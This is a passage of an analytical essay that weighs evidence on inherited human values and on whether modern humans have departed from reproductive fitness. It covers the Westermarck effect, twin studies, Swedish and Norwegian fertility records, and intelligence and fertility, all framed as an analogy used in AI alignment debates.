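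Commenters under the post proposed other ways around the problem. One suggested "proxy matching", in which a simple inborn circuit responds to something that usually accompanies the right concept, and so picks out that concept while the brain is learning it. For example, a newly hatched chick follows whatever large thing moves nearby and soon learns what its mother looks like. If a person or a glider is there instead, the chick imprints on that. Turner replied that imprinting relies on things the chick can see, so it isn't an example of an inaccessible concept. He asked what visible sign could reliably accompany "someone is cheating me".

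Another commenter suggested signals from inside the body. Animals had systems for handling hunger, danger and mating long before they had a cortex, and the cortex learned partly by predicting the state of those systems. Thoughts about an armed stranger would then be linked to bodily fear from the start. Turner agreed that he should have discussed this but doubted that anyone had shown that it works for abstract ideas.

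### Simple detectors as teachers

Byrnes gives the most detailed answer in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026). He divides the brain into a "learning subsystem", which includes the cortex and starts life with more or less random connections, and a "steering subsystem", mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, whose circuits follow genetic instructions. He accepts Turner's point that the steering subsystem contains no labels for learned concepts, but proposes that its crude detectors can train other circuits to recognize those concepts.

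Fear of spiders shows how this would work. A circuit in the brainstem makes the body jittery in response to small things that scuttle. It is a poor spider detector, since a harmless centipede sets it off and a motionless venomous spider may not. Other circuits, in areas such as the amygdala, use information from the cortex about the person's thoughts to learn to predict the jittery reaction. After a few encounters, they respond to the learned concept of a spider, and their prediction can trigger the reaction by itself. The person then feels uneasy on hearing that there is a spider behind the sofa. *Social drives 1*, a later post by Byrnes, points out that genes can provide a detector for a spider in view but need another way to deal with a spider that someone merely believes is nearby.

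The system also needs to learn from the right thought. Someone daydreaming about Taylor Swift when a spider appears should not come to fear Taylor Swift. Byrnes suggests that the detector forces attention onto the spider at the moment of learning, so the daydream is gone before the brain makes the connection.

Byrnes extends this to social feelings. Inborn detectors for faces, voices and ways of walking would train a signal that means roughly "I am thinking of another person". When this signal switches on, the brain would briefly stop attending to its own bodily state and treat any feeling the cortex produces at that moment as a guess about what the other person feels. He derives from this a desire for people one likes to feel pleasure and people one hates to suffer. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* he considers the detectors and the learning from them rock-solid, but calls the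 particular social circuits speculative and oversimplified at best.

*Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (Chen and Macosko, 2026) offers anatomical support for the division. New atlases of the mouse brain sort its neurons by which genes are active in them. Most neurons are in the cortex and cerebellum, but deeper regions such as the hypothalamus and brainstem have the greatest variety of types. Chen and Macosko's explanation is that a learning system can grow by repeating the same parts, whereas each inborn drive or reflex needs its own parts. In rodents, stimulating particular groups of these deep cells produces thirst, itching, nausea or something like the experience of isolation. Electrical stimulation of the same regions in human patients has produced despair, shame and extreme generosity.

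This evidence supports inborn social values less strongly than it appears to. Much of the variety may serve bodily routines such as swallowing, which requires dozens of muscles to contract in the right order. Producing shame by electrically stimulating a brain region shows that the region is involved in shame, but not that genes specify what people feel ashamed of. The paper is also not independent of Byrnes, since it credits him with the idea of the two subsystems and acknowledges his help with the writing.

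Turner and Byrnes agree on more than their titles suggest. Both think that genes influence learned concepts only through things an infant can sense, and that the result depends on what the infant encounters. If nearly all children grow up among people who smile when pleased and cry when hurt, nearly all will learn similar values. An observer might then take those values to be inborn, even though a child raised differently could turn out not to have them.

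### Why siblings avoid sex with each other

Sexual aversion between siblings is the best-studied case in which childhoods do differ. The children of close relatives are more likely to inherit two copies of a harmful gene variant, so selection favours avoiding sex with close relatives. But people cannot perceive relatedness directly. In 1891 the Finnish anthropologist Edvard Westermarck proposed that people lose sexual interest in those they lived with as small children, who for most of history were usually their siblings.

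| Pair | Aversion if people detect kinship itself | Aversion if people respond to growing up together |
|---|---|---|
| Siblings raised together | Yes | Yes |
| Siblings raised apart | Yes | No |
| Unrelated children raised together | No | Yes |

We cannot use ordinary families to tell the two explanations apart, because those families belong in the top row. Two unusual customs produced many people who belong in the bottom row. On many Israeli kibbutzim, unrelated children of about the same age slept, ate and learned together from infancy. Nobody had forbidden them to marry each other, but when Joseph Shepher examined 2,769 marriages of people from kibbutzim in 1971, he found only about a dozen between members of the same peer group, and none between people who had spent all of their first six years together.

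In parts of Taiwan, families used to adopt a small girl and raise her with the son she would later marry. The anthropologist Arthur Wolf compared thousands of these marriages with marriages between people who met as adults. Couples who had grown up together had markedly fewer children and divorced more often. These marriages had low prestige, and families sometimes treated adopted girls badly, which might explain the difference without the aversion Westermarck proposed between people raised together. Wolf's best answer was that the marriages went worst when the girl had arrived before about age three, although girls who came later had the same low status.

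The kibbutz evidence has its own weakness, since people may have many reasons for not marrying each other. When Eran Shor and Dalit Simchai interviewed 60 people from kibbutzim for a 2009 article, many remembered feeling attraction or indifference towards their peers, and few remembered disgust. Growing up together may weaken desire rather than cause the strong revulsion that textbooks describe.

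In *The architecture of human kin detection* (2007), Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides tried to identify the cues people use to detect kin. They asked about 600 people how often they did favours for a particular sibling, whether they would give that sibling a kidney, and how disgusting they found the thought of sex with him or her. One possible cue was seeing one's own mother care for the sibling as a newborn, which only the older of two siblings can do. People who had seen this reported high generosity and disgust however long they had lived with the sibling. Among the others, both rose with the number of years the two had lived together. The same two cues thus seem to control both motives, as one would expect if the brain computes a rough estimate of kinship and uses it for several purposes.

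Later results are more mixed. Luo (2011), in *Is There a Sensitive Period in Human Incest Avoidance?*, found that an age gap of less than about three years predicted stronger aversion to a sister, but only among men who had not seen their mother care for her as a baby. This fits both the mother cue and an early sensitive period. In *Fitness Costs Predict Emotional, Moral, and Attitudinal Inbreeding Aversion*, time spent living with a sister affected women's disgust and moral judgement. Time spent living with a brother did not show the same pattern, even though the mechanism should apply to brothers, but the study had little data on this point.

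Besides growing up together, physical resemblance can also serve as a cue to kinship. *Sibling Relations in Patchwork Families* cites evidence that people can recognize relatives by appearance more often than chance, and that they are more willing to help someone whose face resembles their own. Its own study of families with step- and half-siblings found that living together influences sibling relations more than genetic relatedness does. According to *Family ties*, the consensus view is that humans and other primates identify relatives mainly by association.

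The inherited element therefore seems quite specific, but it differs from the value people would state. They would say that they object to sex with a brother or sister, while their genes probably supply something closer to a rule that reduces attraction to anyone who shared their early childhood, and reduces it further for anyone their mother nursed. Two unrelated people from the same kibbutz nursery who feel no attraction to each other are following this rule, although it does nothing for their fitness. Half-siblings who first meet as adults and marry don't break the rule, because they didn't grow up together. If they later discover that they are related and separate in horror, their motive comes from a learned concept of kinship and a taboo their society taught them.

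### Shared values and different ones

Values that appear in every society are possible evidence that people inherit specific values. To look for such values, Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse searched ethnographers' accounts of 60 societies around the world in *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (2019). They collected moral judgements about seven kinds of behaviour: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed goods fairly, and respecting other people's property. In 961 of the 962 judgements they found, the society regarded the behaviour as good. The exception came from Chuuk, in Micronesia, where stealing openly from others could win admiration as a display of dominance.

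The agreement is impressive, but the search covered only seven behaviours chosen in advance, and few societies had records on all of them. Two societies that approve of both bravery and deference may still rank them very differently. Universal approval could also have causes other than evolved values. Dennett observed that hunters everywhere throw their spears pointed end first, and that nobody needs a gene to explain this. Every society has to settle disputes and persuade people to help, and most may have found similar solutions because few others work.

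Experiments reveal more variety. From the late 1990s, Henrich and colleagues had people in 15 small-scale societies play the *ultimatum game*. One player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Students in rich countries usually offer between 40 and 50 percent. The average offer was 26 percent among the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon, who almost never refused an offer, and 58 percent among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia. Among the Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea, people sometimes refused offers of more than half, possibly because accepting a large gift there creates a burdensome obligation. Societies with more market trade and more work in large groups tended to make higher offers.

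People did not behave as purely selfish players would in any of the 15 societies. This result fits both an inborn concern for fairness that culture adjusts and local habits learned entirely from other people. Tooby and Cosmides can explain the differences between societies as local conditions triggering different inborn responses, while Heyes can explain the similarities as learned solutions to common problems. We therefore can't use the similarities or differences to choose between these accounts without evidence on how the values develop in children.

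Even apparently basic features of the mind can vary between societies. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. A passage quoted in the comments on *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* summarizes tests in 16 societies. For American students, one line had to be about a fifth longer than the other before the two looked equal, whereas San foragers in the Kalahari showed no measurable illusion. The researchers who ran the tests suspected that growing up in rooms with square corners causes the illusion. Anyone who had tested only Americans could easily have concluded that the illusion was part of human nature.

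### What twin studies measure

Twin studies find that genes influence people's values, and many readers take this to mean that the values are inborn. The *heritability* of a trait is the share of the differences between people, in a particular population, that goes with genetic differences between them:

h² = V_G / V_P

V_P is the total variance of the trait and V_G the part due to genes. Researchers can estimate it because identical twins share nearly all their gene variants, while fraternal twins share on average half of those that vary. If both kinds of twin grow up in equally similar surroundings, and genetic effects simply add up, then

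h² ≈ 2(r_identical − r_fraternal)

where each r is the correlation between the members of a pair. If identical twins' opinions on some question correlate at 0.50 and fraternal twins' at 0.34, the heritability is 0.32. That was roughly the average that John Alford, Carolyn Funk and John Hibbing reported in 2005 for 28 political attitudes among American twins.

A heritability of 0.32 means that genetic differences account for about a third of the variation in an opinion across a population, not a third of any one person's opinion. It doesn't measure how far genes explain a value that everybody holds. The philosopher Ned Block gives the example of fingers. Genes cause people to grow five on each hand, but the heritability of finger number is close to zero because most people with fewer lost them in accidents. In 1950s America, when mostly women wore earrings, wearing them was highly heritable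 because the difference went with the sex chromosomes, even though no gene contained instructions about jewellery.

Twin studies measure only differences between people, so they could not detect a love of one's children that every human being inherited equally. Strong selection for one version of a trait tends to remove genetic variation in it, so the most important evolved values might have unusually low heritability. Conversely, genes that make people slightly more anxious or more curious could affect their politics without containing any political content. Turner has made the same point about mathematics, which is heritable although our ancestors had no algebra for selection to favour. Twin studies are good evidence against the idea that people begin life identical and only experience makes their values differ, but they provide almost no evidence about which values the species has in common.

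### What people could have kept or lost

The evidence fits inherited signals better than it fits either a pure ability to learn or a set of finished values. Some of these signals are quite definite, such as pain, hunger, sweetness, the attraction of faces, and probably a loss of sexual desire for childhood companions. A pure ability to learn would not explain why deer mice raised by foster parents of another species still dig their own species' burrows, and it would be surprising if humans had lost every such instinct. It is much less clear that anyone inherits a value such as justice or family loyalty as a finished whole. Whether people inherit social motives like compassion is an open question, and the brain circuits Byrnes proposes for them are hypotheses.

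Claims about keeping or losing an inherited element can be precise when that element is a signal. In an example from Chen and Macosko, caribou time their migration by day length, while the plants they eat grow according to temperature. As the climate warms, the herds arrive at the wrong time. They have kept their inherited rule exactly, but it now serves them worse. The human taste for sugar is a similar case, and the argument from evolution is well supported there.

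Status is a harder case. A boy may want to sit with the popular children and also dream of being a film star. An observer can describe both as seeking status, but Byrnes has argued that the boy need not have a single concept that unites them. Some inborn circuit may simply make it pleasant to imagine being liked, and the boy learns what gets people liked where he lives. Suppose he grows up to spend his evenings winning approval from strangers on the internet. Whether he has kept his evolved values depends on whether they include being liked or, more narrowly, having standing among people who could help him survive. His behaviour doesn't show which description is right, and neither do his genes, as far as anyone can read them.

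This affects both sides of the dispute. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument depends on people having kept the same proxies after those proxies stopped tracking fitness, but a learned value has no fixed form to keep. A person with Stone Age genes and a modern childhood may want things that no ancestor wanted. The departure from fitness then has two parts, because inherited signals no longer track fitness and learned values no longer track the signals. Critics who answer that humans still want what evolution made them want have a different problem. If they infer the evolved wants from what people want today, their list will match today's people no matter how much values have changed since the Stone Age. A fair test needs an independent description of the inherited mechanism, like the one that kibbutz and Taiwanese marriages provided for incest aversion. Very few human values have been tested this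 way.

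## Whether people have departed from fitness

The claim that people have departed from fitness can mean that they do not aim at it, or that their actions no longer produce it. Either can be true without the other. A salmon has no idea of fitness but behaves in ways that produce it, and a man who wants a hundred descendants may die childless. Soares's thought experiments are about aims and Cannell's population figures are about results, so Soares and Cannell can both be right.

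### What people aim at

Soares asks how you would feel about being killed now and replaced by something that used your atoms to spread your genes as effectively as possible. Most people would find this abhorrent, though it would be about the best possible offer for someone who cared only about inclusive fitness.

A refusal might show only that people dislike being killed. Soares helps address this by adding that he would accept eagerly if the replacement would instead promote everything he values, partly because he expects it would soon bring him back. But many people would turn down that offer too, so their refusal of the first one is weak evidence about fitness in particular.

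Egg and sperm donation is a better test because the person stays alive. A commenter on *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* points out that people who understand inclusive fitness, and know that donating would raise theirs, often still don't donate. If men wanted fitness above all, they might pay their life savings to be sperm donors. A sperm donor can have hundreds of children, but very few men envy the one whom a Dutch court ordered to stop donating in 2023, after he had fathered at least 550.

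Cannell replies that many people have pursued descendants on purpose. He cites the old nobility, who talked of bloodlines, and the command to be fruitful and multiply. The term "inclusive fitness" dates only from 1964, so he thinks it pedantic to require people to have had it in mind. In his view, an ancient Sumerian who lived for the success of his children and kin was pursuing fitness as explicitly as anyone could.

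That holds for the Sumerian, but the nobility are a weaker example. A duke who left everything to one legitimate son and ignored his children by the maids was protecting a title, since the other children carried just as many of his genes.

Many people want something close to fitness, but hardly anyone wants fitness above everything else. This was probably just as true 50,000 years ago, so what people want can't be what changed. Yudkowsky's claim in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* that a link broke late in human history therefore depends on a change in results.

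### Birth control before the pill

Yudkowsky dates people's departure from fitness to a recent burst of technology that included contraception. Sotala objects that people have always limited their families. The desire for sex was never enough to produce descendants, because a baby dies within days if nobody looks after it. Parents also had to want children and want to care for them, and they could resort to infanticide after a birth.

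Sotala's evidence comes from a book on the anthropology of childhood. The Ache, foragers in Paraguay, killed about a fifth of their children. The Tapirapé of central Brazil allowed three children per family. Among the Ayoreo of Bolivia, 54 of the 141 births in one study ended in infanticide, often because the mother did not yet have a stable partner. Cannell adds that devices like condoms are at least 5,000 years old and that many premodern peoples knew of herbal methods.

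Sotala also argues that people have had more children when children were more useful. Foragers have to carry small children and feed older ones well into their teens, so they want few. Farmers can put a young child to work, so they want many. On this account, people evolved several desires and a way of weighing them that depends on circumstances. Children are expensive to raise in a modern city, so people want few, as foragers did. The economist Robin Hanson has suggested that wealth is returning people to forager habits more generally.

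The anthropology supports the first part of this better than the second. Deliberate limits on family size are certainly old, although Sotala's source describes the Ache as unusually direct about them. But forager families were not small by modern standards. A 1993 comparison of traditional societies by Gillian Bentley and colleagues found that women averaged 5.6 births in foraging groups and 6.6 in intensive farming groups. Ache women in the forest had about eight. Nearly half of forager children died before adulthood, but 5.6 births would still leave almost three survivors per woman. American women now average 1.6 births, which *Historic Low Fertility Rate in the United States* (Chamie, 2026) describes as a record low. That is far below the forager average even after child deaths, so a return to forager habits cannot fully explain it.

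Limiting births can increase fitness if enough more of the children survive as a result. Suppose that a mother who gives birth every two years has ten children, of whom a quarter survive, and that a mother who waits four years has five, of whom 60 percent survive. The first raises 2.5 children on average, and the second raises three. *Ultimate Context of the Termination of Parental Investment* describes !Kung mothers in the Kalahari who carry each child for longer where predators are common, and so put off the next pregnancy. Gillespie, Russell and Lummaa (2008), in *When fecundity does not equal fitness*, used church registers to follow three generations of Finns in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, before modern healthcare. They found evidence of a trade-off between the number of children a woman bore and those children's survival and reproduction.

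Infanticide among foragers therefore doesn't show that people have always put other things ahead of having descendants. Some of it probably left parents with more descendants. To tell whether modern contraception is different, we need to know whether having a small family still increases the number of descendants.

### Four generations of Swedes

Parents with two children can spend more on each than parents with six, and if the advantage lasts, they could end up with more great-grandchildren. Biologists have built several models in which this happens. According to *The Reproductive Ecology of Industrial Societies, Part I*, early work on the subject was mostly theoretical, and behavioural ecologists tended to assume that people in industrial countries were not maximizing fitness because birth rates were low and many people were childless.

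Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012), in *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*, tested the idea directly. They began with all 14,192 live births at Uppsala University Hospital between 1915 and 1929, traced 98 percent of them through parish archives, and excluded people who later emigrated for good. For the remaining 13,672, they used Swedish registers to find every recorded biological descendant born by the end of 2009. They also knew the parents' class and how many children they had.

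Some of the youngest descendants had not finished having children, so Goodman and colleagues estimated each person's long-term fitness as

W = Σ r_d v_d

where the sum covers all living descendants. Here r_d is the person's relatedness to descendant d (0.5 for a child, 0.25 for a grandchild, and so on), and v_d is the number of further children that d could expect, given their age, sex and existing children. A grandchild expected to have 1.6 more children adds 0.25 × 1.6 = 0.4. A child of 70 adds nothing.

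Small families did bring social success. People from families of one or two children had school marks a third of a standard deviation higher than people from families of seven or more. They were also more likely to enter university and earned more. The benefit was greatest in well-off families. It lasted to the original parents' great-grandchildren but weakened, with the size of the original family explaining 2 percent of the variation in education among the children and 0.3 percent among the great-grandchildren.

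None of this led to more descendants. Children from small families were more likely to survive, but in later generations small families had no advantage in survival, marriage or number of children. In the Uppsala group, estimated fitness rose almost linearly with the number of children a person had, without leveling off even for the largest families. The number of children correlated with long-term fitness at 0.84, and the number of grandchildren at 0.97. Members of the group averaged 1.7 children, far fewer than would have maximized their descendants.

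Collins explains in *Socioeconomic status versus fitness* that the gains in status are not enough to support the theory that investing in fewer children raises fitness. The investment must eventually lead to more children, and in Sweden it had not done so after several generations.

The study is limited to one region of Sweden, which has an unusually strong welfare state. People who had large families may also have been healthier to begin with, which would hide some of the disadvantage of having an extra child. And in a theoretical model by James Boone and Karen Kessler, high status helps mainly in rare disasters, when rich families survive and poor ones do not. Sweden had no such disaster between 1915 and 2009. Small families could still prove advantageous in a later one, but their social advantage faded so steadily that it is doubtful much of it would be left by then.

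The dates don't fit well with Yudkowsky's emphasis on technology. The pill reached Sweden in 1964, when the youngest members of the group were about 35, so most of them had their small families without it. Something other than the pill had changed how many children people wanted or could afford.

The anthropologist Hillard Kaplan theorizes that people evolved to strive for wealth and status, and to balance having children against them, because wealth and status used to lead to more surviving children. In a modern economy, people can spend almost unlimited time and schooling competing for status, while nearly every child survives anyway. In his account, people therefore keep pursuing status after it has stopped leading to more descendants. *Disentangling wealth effects on fertility in 64 low- and middle-income countries* describes a pattern that fits this theory. Studies of small-scale societies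 have often found that richer people have more children, but in societies tied into markets the association is often absent or reversed.

Under Kaplan's theory, Sotala is right that the old drives still operate, and Yudkowsky is right that they now lead away from fitness. Sotala agreed with a commenter who said that the drives had stayed the same while their consequences changed. He objected only to a stronger claim that he thought many readers had taken from the argument, that human behaviour has become completely divorced from what selection favoured. He has a good case, since 78 percent of people in a 2022 survey he cites either had children or wanted them.

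### Eight billion people

Cannell thinks these details miss the point. Humans outnumber a typical great ape species by more than 10,000 to one. He argues that humans would rank near the top if species were scored on evolutionary success, and that a critic who complains about condoms is like an engineer who objects to one part of a machine that works superbly. He also thinks evolution provided a backup, since some people consciously want many descendants, and the genes behind that wish would spread if other motives failed too often.

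His arithmetic is correct. Chimpanzees number a few hundred thousand at most, and there are more than eight billion people. But selection within a species increases relative frequency, which can rise while the total falls, as TekhneMakre's two imaginary genes illustrated. TekhneMakre adds that people obviously fail to maximize the relative frequency of their genes, given their opportunities, and that they often know this and don't change what they do.

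The same standard also weakens an argument on the other side, because falling birth rates measure relative success no better than rising populations do. If every woman in a country had exactly 1.5 children, the population would shrink by a quarter each generation, but no gene variant would gain on any other. A low average matters only because any couple there could outdo their neighbours by having a third child, and most choose not to. The evidence for a departure is that people decline such opportunities, so the Swedish result and the reluctant sperm donors are better evidence than any national birth rate.

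### Standards that nobody could fail

Each side accuses the other of choosing a standard that guarantees the answer. TekhneMakre tells Cannell that misalignment becomes impossible by definition if you run a large search, pick out some extreme result, and then say the search was for that result all along.

Cannell's standard is not quite circular, because a species could fail it. He would count a species as misaligned if it became intelligent and then died out because its members stopped reproducing. But every living species passes this test, including some with only a few hundred members left, so the test is too lenient to show that human desires are well matched to anything.

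Sotala's position is more open to the charge of circularity. If evolution gave people desires for children, art, stories and company, and a complicated way of weighing them, then someone with five children and someone with none are both following the evolved weights. He avoids the circularity only when he makes a prediction, such as that family size follows the costs and benefits of children. That prediction gets the direction of the modern change right, but it does not explain why people with plenty of money have far fewer children than they could raise.

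Yudkowsky and Soares have a similar problem. If everyone had ten children, Soares could still say, correctly, that they did it out of love and not for their genes. No number of children could count against that claim, because it is about motives. But the same is true of every other animal, so the claim cannot show that intelligence made people depart from fitness. To show that, Yudkowsky and Soares have to accept a test of results that people could have passed. Goodman and colleagues ran such a test on people in Uppsala, who failed it.

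### Falling birth rates and a possible recovery

The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024*, which the UN Population Division still presented as its current edition in October 2026, puts world fertility at 2.25 births per woman, down from 3.31 in 1990. Replacement, the level at which each generation is as large as the last, is about 2.1 where nearly all children survive and somewhat higher elsewhere. IISD's *Global Population to Peak This Century* reports that more than half of all countries are already below 2.1 and that the UN projects the world's population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. The population is still growing because the large generations born when birth rates were higher are now having children.

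Fertility may be falling faster than the UN projects. In an abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026), the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick conclude that humanity's fertility is probably below replacement as of 2026, for the first time ever. They fitted a model to data from 236 countries since 1950 and found a country-specific downward trend in 219 of them, with no sign of levelling off in any. Birth rates have fallen mainly outside the rich countries, and mainly among women with less money and schooling, so wealth and careers cannot be the whole explanation. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick conjecture that modern life makes it hard to have a third child and easy to have none. *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* (Aris, 2026) reports that they expect the population to peak in 2056, three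 decades before the UN's date.

Selection might eventually reverse the decline. Children from large families tend to have somewhat larger families themselves, for both genetic and cultural reasons, so people who want many children make up a growing share of each generation. Collins and the economist Lionel Page argued in 2019 that this makes a stable world population unlikely in the foreseeable future. In a 2014 model by Martin Kolk, Daniel Cownden and Magnus Enquist, the resemblance between parents and children pushes fertility up over time, but low fertility can persist if new ways of life that favour small families keep appearing.

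A calculation shows how much depends on whether children have families as large as the ones they grew up in. Suppose a population starts at 100, and 1 percent of it belongs to a group whose women have three children each, while other women have 1.5. In one version, everyone keeps to the family size they grew up with. In the other, a third of the children in the high-fertility group leave it and have 1.5 children per woman, like everyone else.

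| Generations | Total, if all stay | High-fertility share | Total, if a third leave | High-fertility share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1% | 100 | 1% |
| 3 | 45 | 7% | 44 | 2% |
| 6 | 29 | 39% | 20 | 5% |
| 9 | 46 | 84% | 10 | 10% |
| 12 | 133 | 98% | 6 | 16% |

If everyone stays, the population falls for about six generations, or 180 years, and then grows quickly. If a third leave, two of every three children remain, which only just replaces the group, and the total sinks towards 3 percent of where it started. Commenters under Cannell's post disagreed about which version is more realistic. One expected groups such as the Amish to inherit the world. Another answered that such groups owe their size to culture more than to genes, that none is immune to outside influence, and that they could keep their children in only by a rigidity that the rest of society would not tolerate. (Whether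 fertility also differs by intelligence is a separate matter.)

Genes that strengthen the wish for children would be harder to leave behind than a religious community, but they would take longer to matter. Any one of them probably has a small effect, and circumstances may change so that it no longer helps before it has spread.

### How long each side needs

Yudkowsky and Soares claim that minds shaped in one world went on wanting the same things in another and did badly by the old standard of fitness. This would remain true of those minds whatever selection did next, so the claim needs only a few generations of evidence, and the Swedish record is long enough to provide them.

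Cannell's argument depends on measuring over a much longer period that ends at the present. The human population has grown enormously between the origin of the species and 2026. He reasonably refuses to count a future extinction against his argument, since nobody has observed one, but by the same standard he can't count a future recovery in its favour. He also hopes that people will eventually move beyond biology, which TekhneMakre took as an admission that Cannell himself does not want what evolution favours.

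Sotala's claim that the same drives have always operated covers tens of thousands of years, and records of living foragers are weak evidence for so long a period. Those who think small families increase fitness in the long run need evidence from a period long enough to include a catastrophe.

If birth rates do recover through selection, the recovery will take centuries. It will happen because the descendants of people who wanted five children come to greatly outnumber the descendants of people who wanted two, not because people who wanted two came to want five.

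## Whether more intelligent people depart further

If intelligence led people away from reproductive fitness, the most intelligent people may have departed from it the most. Researchers can check this better than most parts of the argument from evolution, because armies have tested the intelligence of whole generations of young men and governments keep records of those men's children.

### Escaping the genes or serving them better

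The psychologist Keith Stanovich argues in *The Robot's Rebellion* (2004) that thinking lets people act against their genes' interests. Following Richard Dawkins, he calls genes "replicators" and the bodies that carry them "vehicles". What spreads a gene is not always good for its vehicle, and in his view humans are the only vehicles that have ever thought of rebelling. According to Metapsychology's review of the book, fixed responses could not cope with increasingly complex problems, so humans also evolved a general-purpose ability to reason, which they can use for their own purposes.

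Stanovich connects this ability with intelligence in an interview, Beautiful Minds' *Rationality, Bias, Politics, and AI*. To question a goal, a person has to imagine having a different one without confusing the imagined situation with the real one. He conjectures that tests of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, mainly measure how well people can keep the two apart. But people who can do this do not always do it. In his research, test scores correlate at about 0.5 with skill in reasoning about probabilities, at about 0.3 with avoiding overconfidence, and only weakly with how people weigh present against future rewards. None of these tasks involves questioning what one wants, so his theory gives only a weak reason to expect the most intelligent people to rebel most.

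The economist David Friedman suggests in *Why isn’t Everyone a Genius?* that more intelligent people are more likely to see the conflict between their genes' interests and their own, and to act in their own interest. In his metaphor, his genes want him to raise as many children as possible, while he wants a long and happy life. They bribe him with the pleasures of sex and children's company, but he has sex with contraception and gets a cat or a dog for company.

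Friedman offers this as one reason why selection has not made everyone a genius. He contrasts it with the advantages of intelligence, which should help people get food, avoid predators and attract partners, and so have more children. He also describes a case in which the benefit of being clever shrinks as clever people become more common, until people at every level of intelligence have the same number of descendants. A commenter objects that the brains of human ancestors grew for at least three million years, which does not look like a settled state.

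Satoshi Kanazawa, an evolutionary psychologist, has a more specific and much disputed theory. He holds that general intelligence evolved to deal with problems that were new to our ancestors, and infers that more intelligent people more readily take up evolutionarily new values, such as atheism and concern for unrelated strangers. In *Why liberals and atheists are more intelligent* (2010), he suggested that intelligence may not affect how much people value children, marriage and family, because those values are old. In *Intelligence and childlessness* (2014), he predicted that more intelligent people would more often choose to have no children, because that choice is new. The theory yields either prediction, depending on whether one applies it to valuing children or to choosing not to have them, so it is hard to see what result would count against it.

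### Swedish men and their brothers

For decades, Sweden required nearly all young men to take a day or two of tests before military service, including tests of logical, spatial, verbal and technical ability. Kolk and Barclay (2019), in *Cognitive ability and fertility among Swedish men born 1951–1967*, linked the scores of 779,146 men to official records of their children. They counted the children when the men were at least 45, and in most cases about 50.

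More intelligent men had more children. The overall average was 1.80. Men in the lowest of nine score groups averaged 1.41, and men in the groups above the middle averaged between 1.87 and 1.89. Men the army excused from the test, probably because of disabilities, averaged 1.0.

Family background might explain this, since wealthy or healthy parents could raise both a son's score and his chances of becoming a father. Kolk and Barclay therefore compared full brothers, who share parents, a home and usually a school, and found that the pattern was stronger.

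| IQ score | Number of children, compared with brothers of IQ 100 |
|---|---|
| Below 76 | 0.56 fewer |
| 81 to 89 | 0.12 fewer |
| 111 to 119 | 0.06 more |
| Above 126 | 0.09 more |

Most of the difference comes from men in the lowest group, who were about twice as likely to be childless as men with average scores. Above the average, higher intelligence made little difference to how many children men had. It did not lead them to have fewer, whereas Friedman's argument predicts that it would if nothing offset the effect. But men in every group had far fewer children than they could have raised, and the gap of half a child between the highest and lowest groups is small compared with that shortfall.

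The result depends on how old the men are when researchers count their children. Fathers in the lowest-scoring group had their first child at 27.6 on average, and fathers in the highest-scoring group at 31. If Kolk and Barclay had stopped counting before the men turned 30, they would have found the opposite result, with low-scoring men having about twice as many children as the highest-scoring ones. Some earlier studies stopped counting when participants were in their early thirties or younger.

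Norwegian records show a similar pattern. Bratsberg and Rogeberg (2023), in *Stability and change in male fertility patterns by cognitive ability*, studied 953,692 men born between 1950 and 1981. Over those years, men's average number of children by age 40 fell from 1.9 to 1.5, women entered paid work in large numbers, and contraception and abortion became easier to obtain. More intelligent men tended to have more children, and the strength of this link stayed about the same throughout. If every child had inherited their father's score exactly, the average would have risen by about half an IQ point in a generation. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that new technology gives the cleverest men a way to avoid having children that others fail to use.

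Kolk and Barclay (2020) then asked why low-scoring men had fewer children, in *Do income and marriage mediate the relationship between cognitive ability and fertility?* Income explained part of it. Low-scoring men who earned more than the median had about as many children as high-scoring men, but few of them earned that much. Marriage explained more. The chance of ever marrying differed by about 20 percentage points between the lowest and highest groups, and among men who had married, even the lowest group had only about 0.1 fewer children than average. Kolk and Barclay conclude that low-scoring men have few children mainly because they fail to attract a partner for a stable relationship.

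That may be right, but some men marry because they want children, so comparing married men cannot fully separate opportunity from desire. In line with the hypothesis of escape, never-married men with the highest scores were more likely to be childless than those with average scores, possibly by choice. But these men were too few to affect the overall pattern, and the difference did not appear when Kolk and Barclay compared brothers.

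### Women, other countries and genes

Conscription covered almost only men, and results for women give less support to the idea that intelligence leads people to have more children. Kanazawa used a British study of people born in one week of March 1958. At 23, both men and women with higher childhood test scores were more likely to say they intended to have no children. By 47, only the women with higher scores were more likely to be childless. Each additional 15 IQ points lowered a woman's odds of becoming a mother by 21 to 25 percent. If 85 percent of women with average scores become mothers, about 81 or 82 percent of women scoring 15 points higher would. Education and earnings did not account for the difference.

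Results from elsewhere vary. In their review of earlier research, Kolk and Barclay report small negative links in the United States for people born in the later twentieth century, more consistently for women than for men. They also cite negative links in Taiwan and China and no overall link in Scotland. In several American studies, the link disappeared after researchers accounted for education.

Geneticists have studied this question using *polygenic scores*, which add up the small effects of many gene variants associated with a trait. In *Selection against variants in the genome associated with educational attainment*, Kong, Frigge and colleagues (2017) calculated a score for educational attainment for 109,120 Icelanders born between 1910 and 1975. Each additional standard deviation in the score was associated with 0.084 fewer children for women and 0.054 fewer for men. The link disappeared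 when they excluded children born to mothers aged 21 or younger and fathers aged 22 or younger.

*Human Capital Mediates Natural Selection in Contemporary Humans* (Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui, 2022) found the same trend among 409,629 people in Britain. Scores that predict more education and higher earnings also predicted fewer children. *Natural Selection Across Three Generations of Americans* (Hugh-Jones and Edwards, 2024) found a consistent pattern in a sample of 8,827 white Americans, their siblings and their grandchildren. Hugh-Jones and Edwards estimate that selection lowers average intelligence by about 0.6 IQ points per generation, though they say this can only be a guess. Actual test scores rose during the twentieth century, so changes in people's surroundings must have had a much larger effect.

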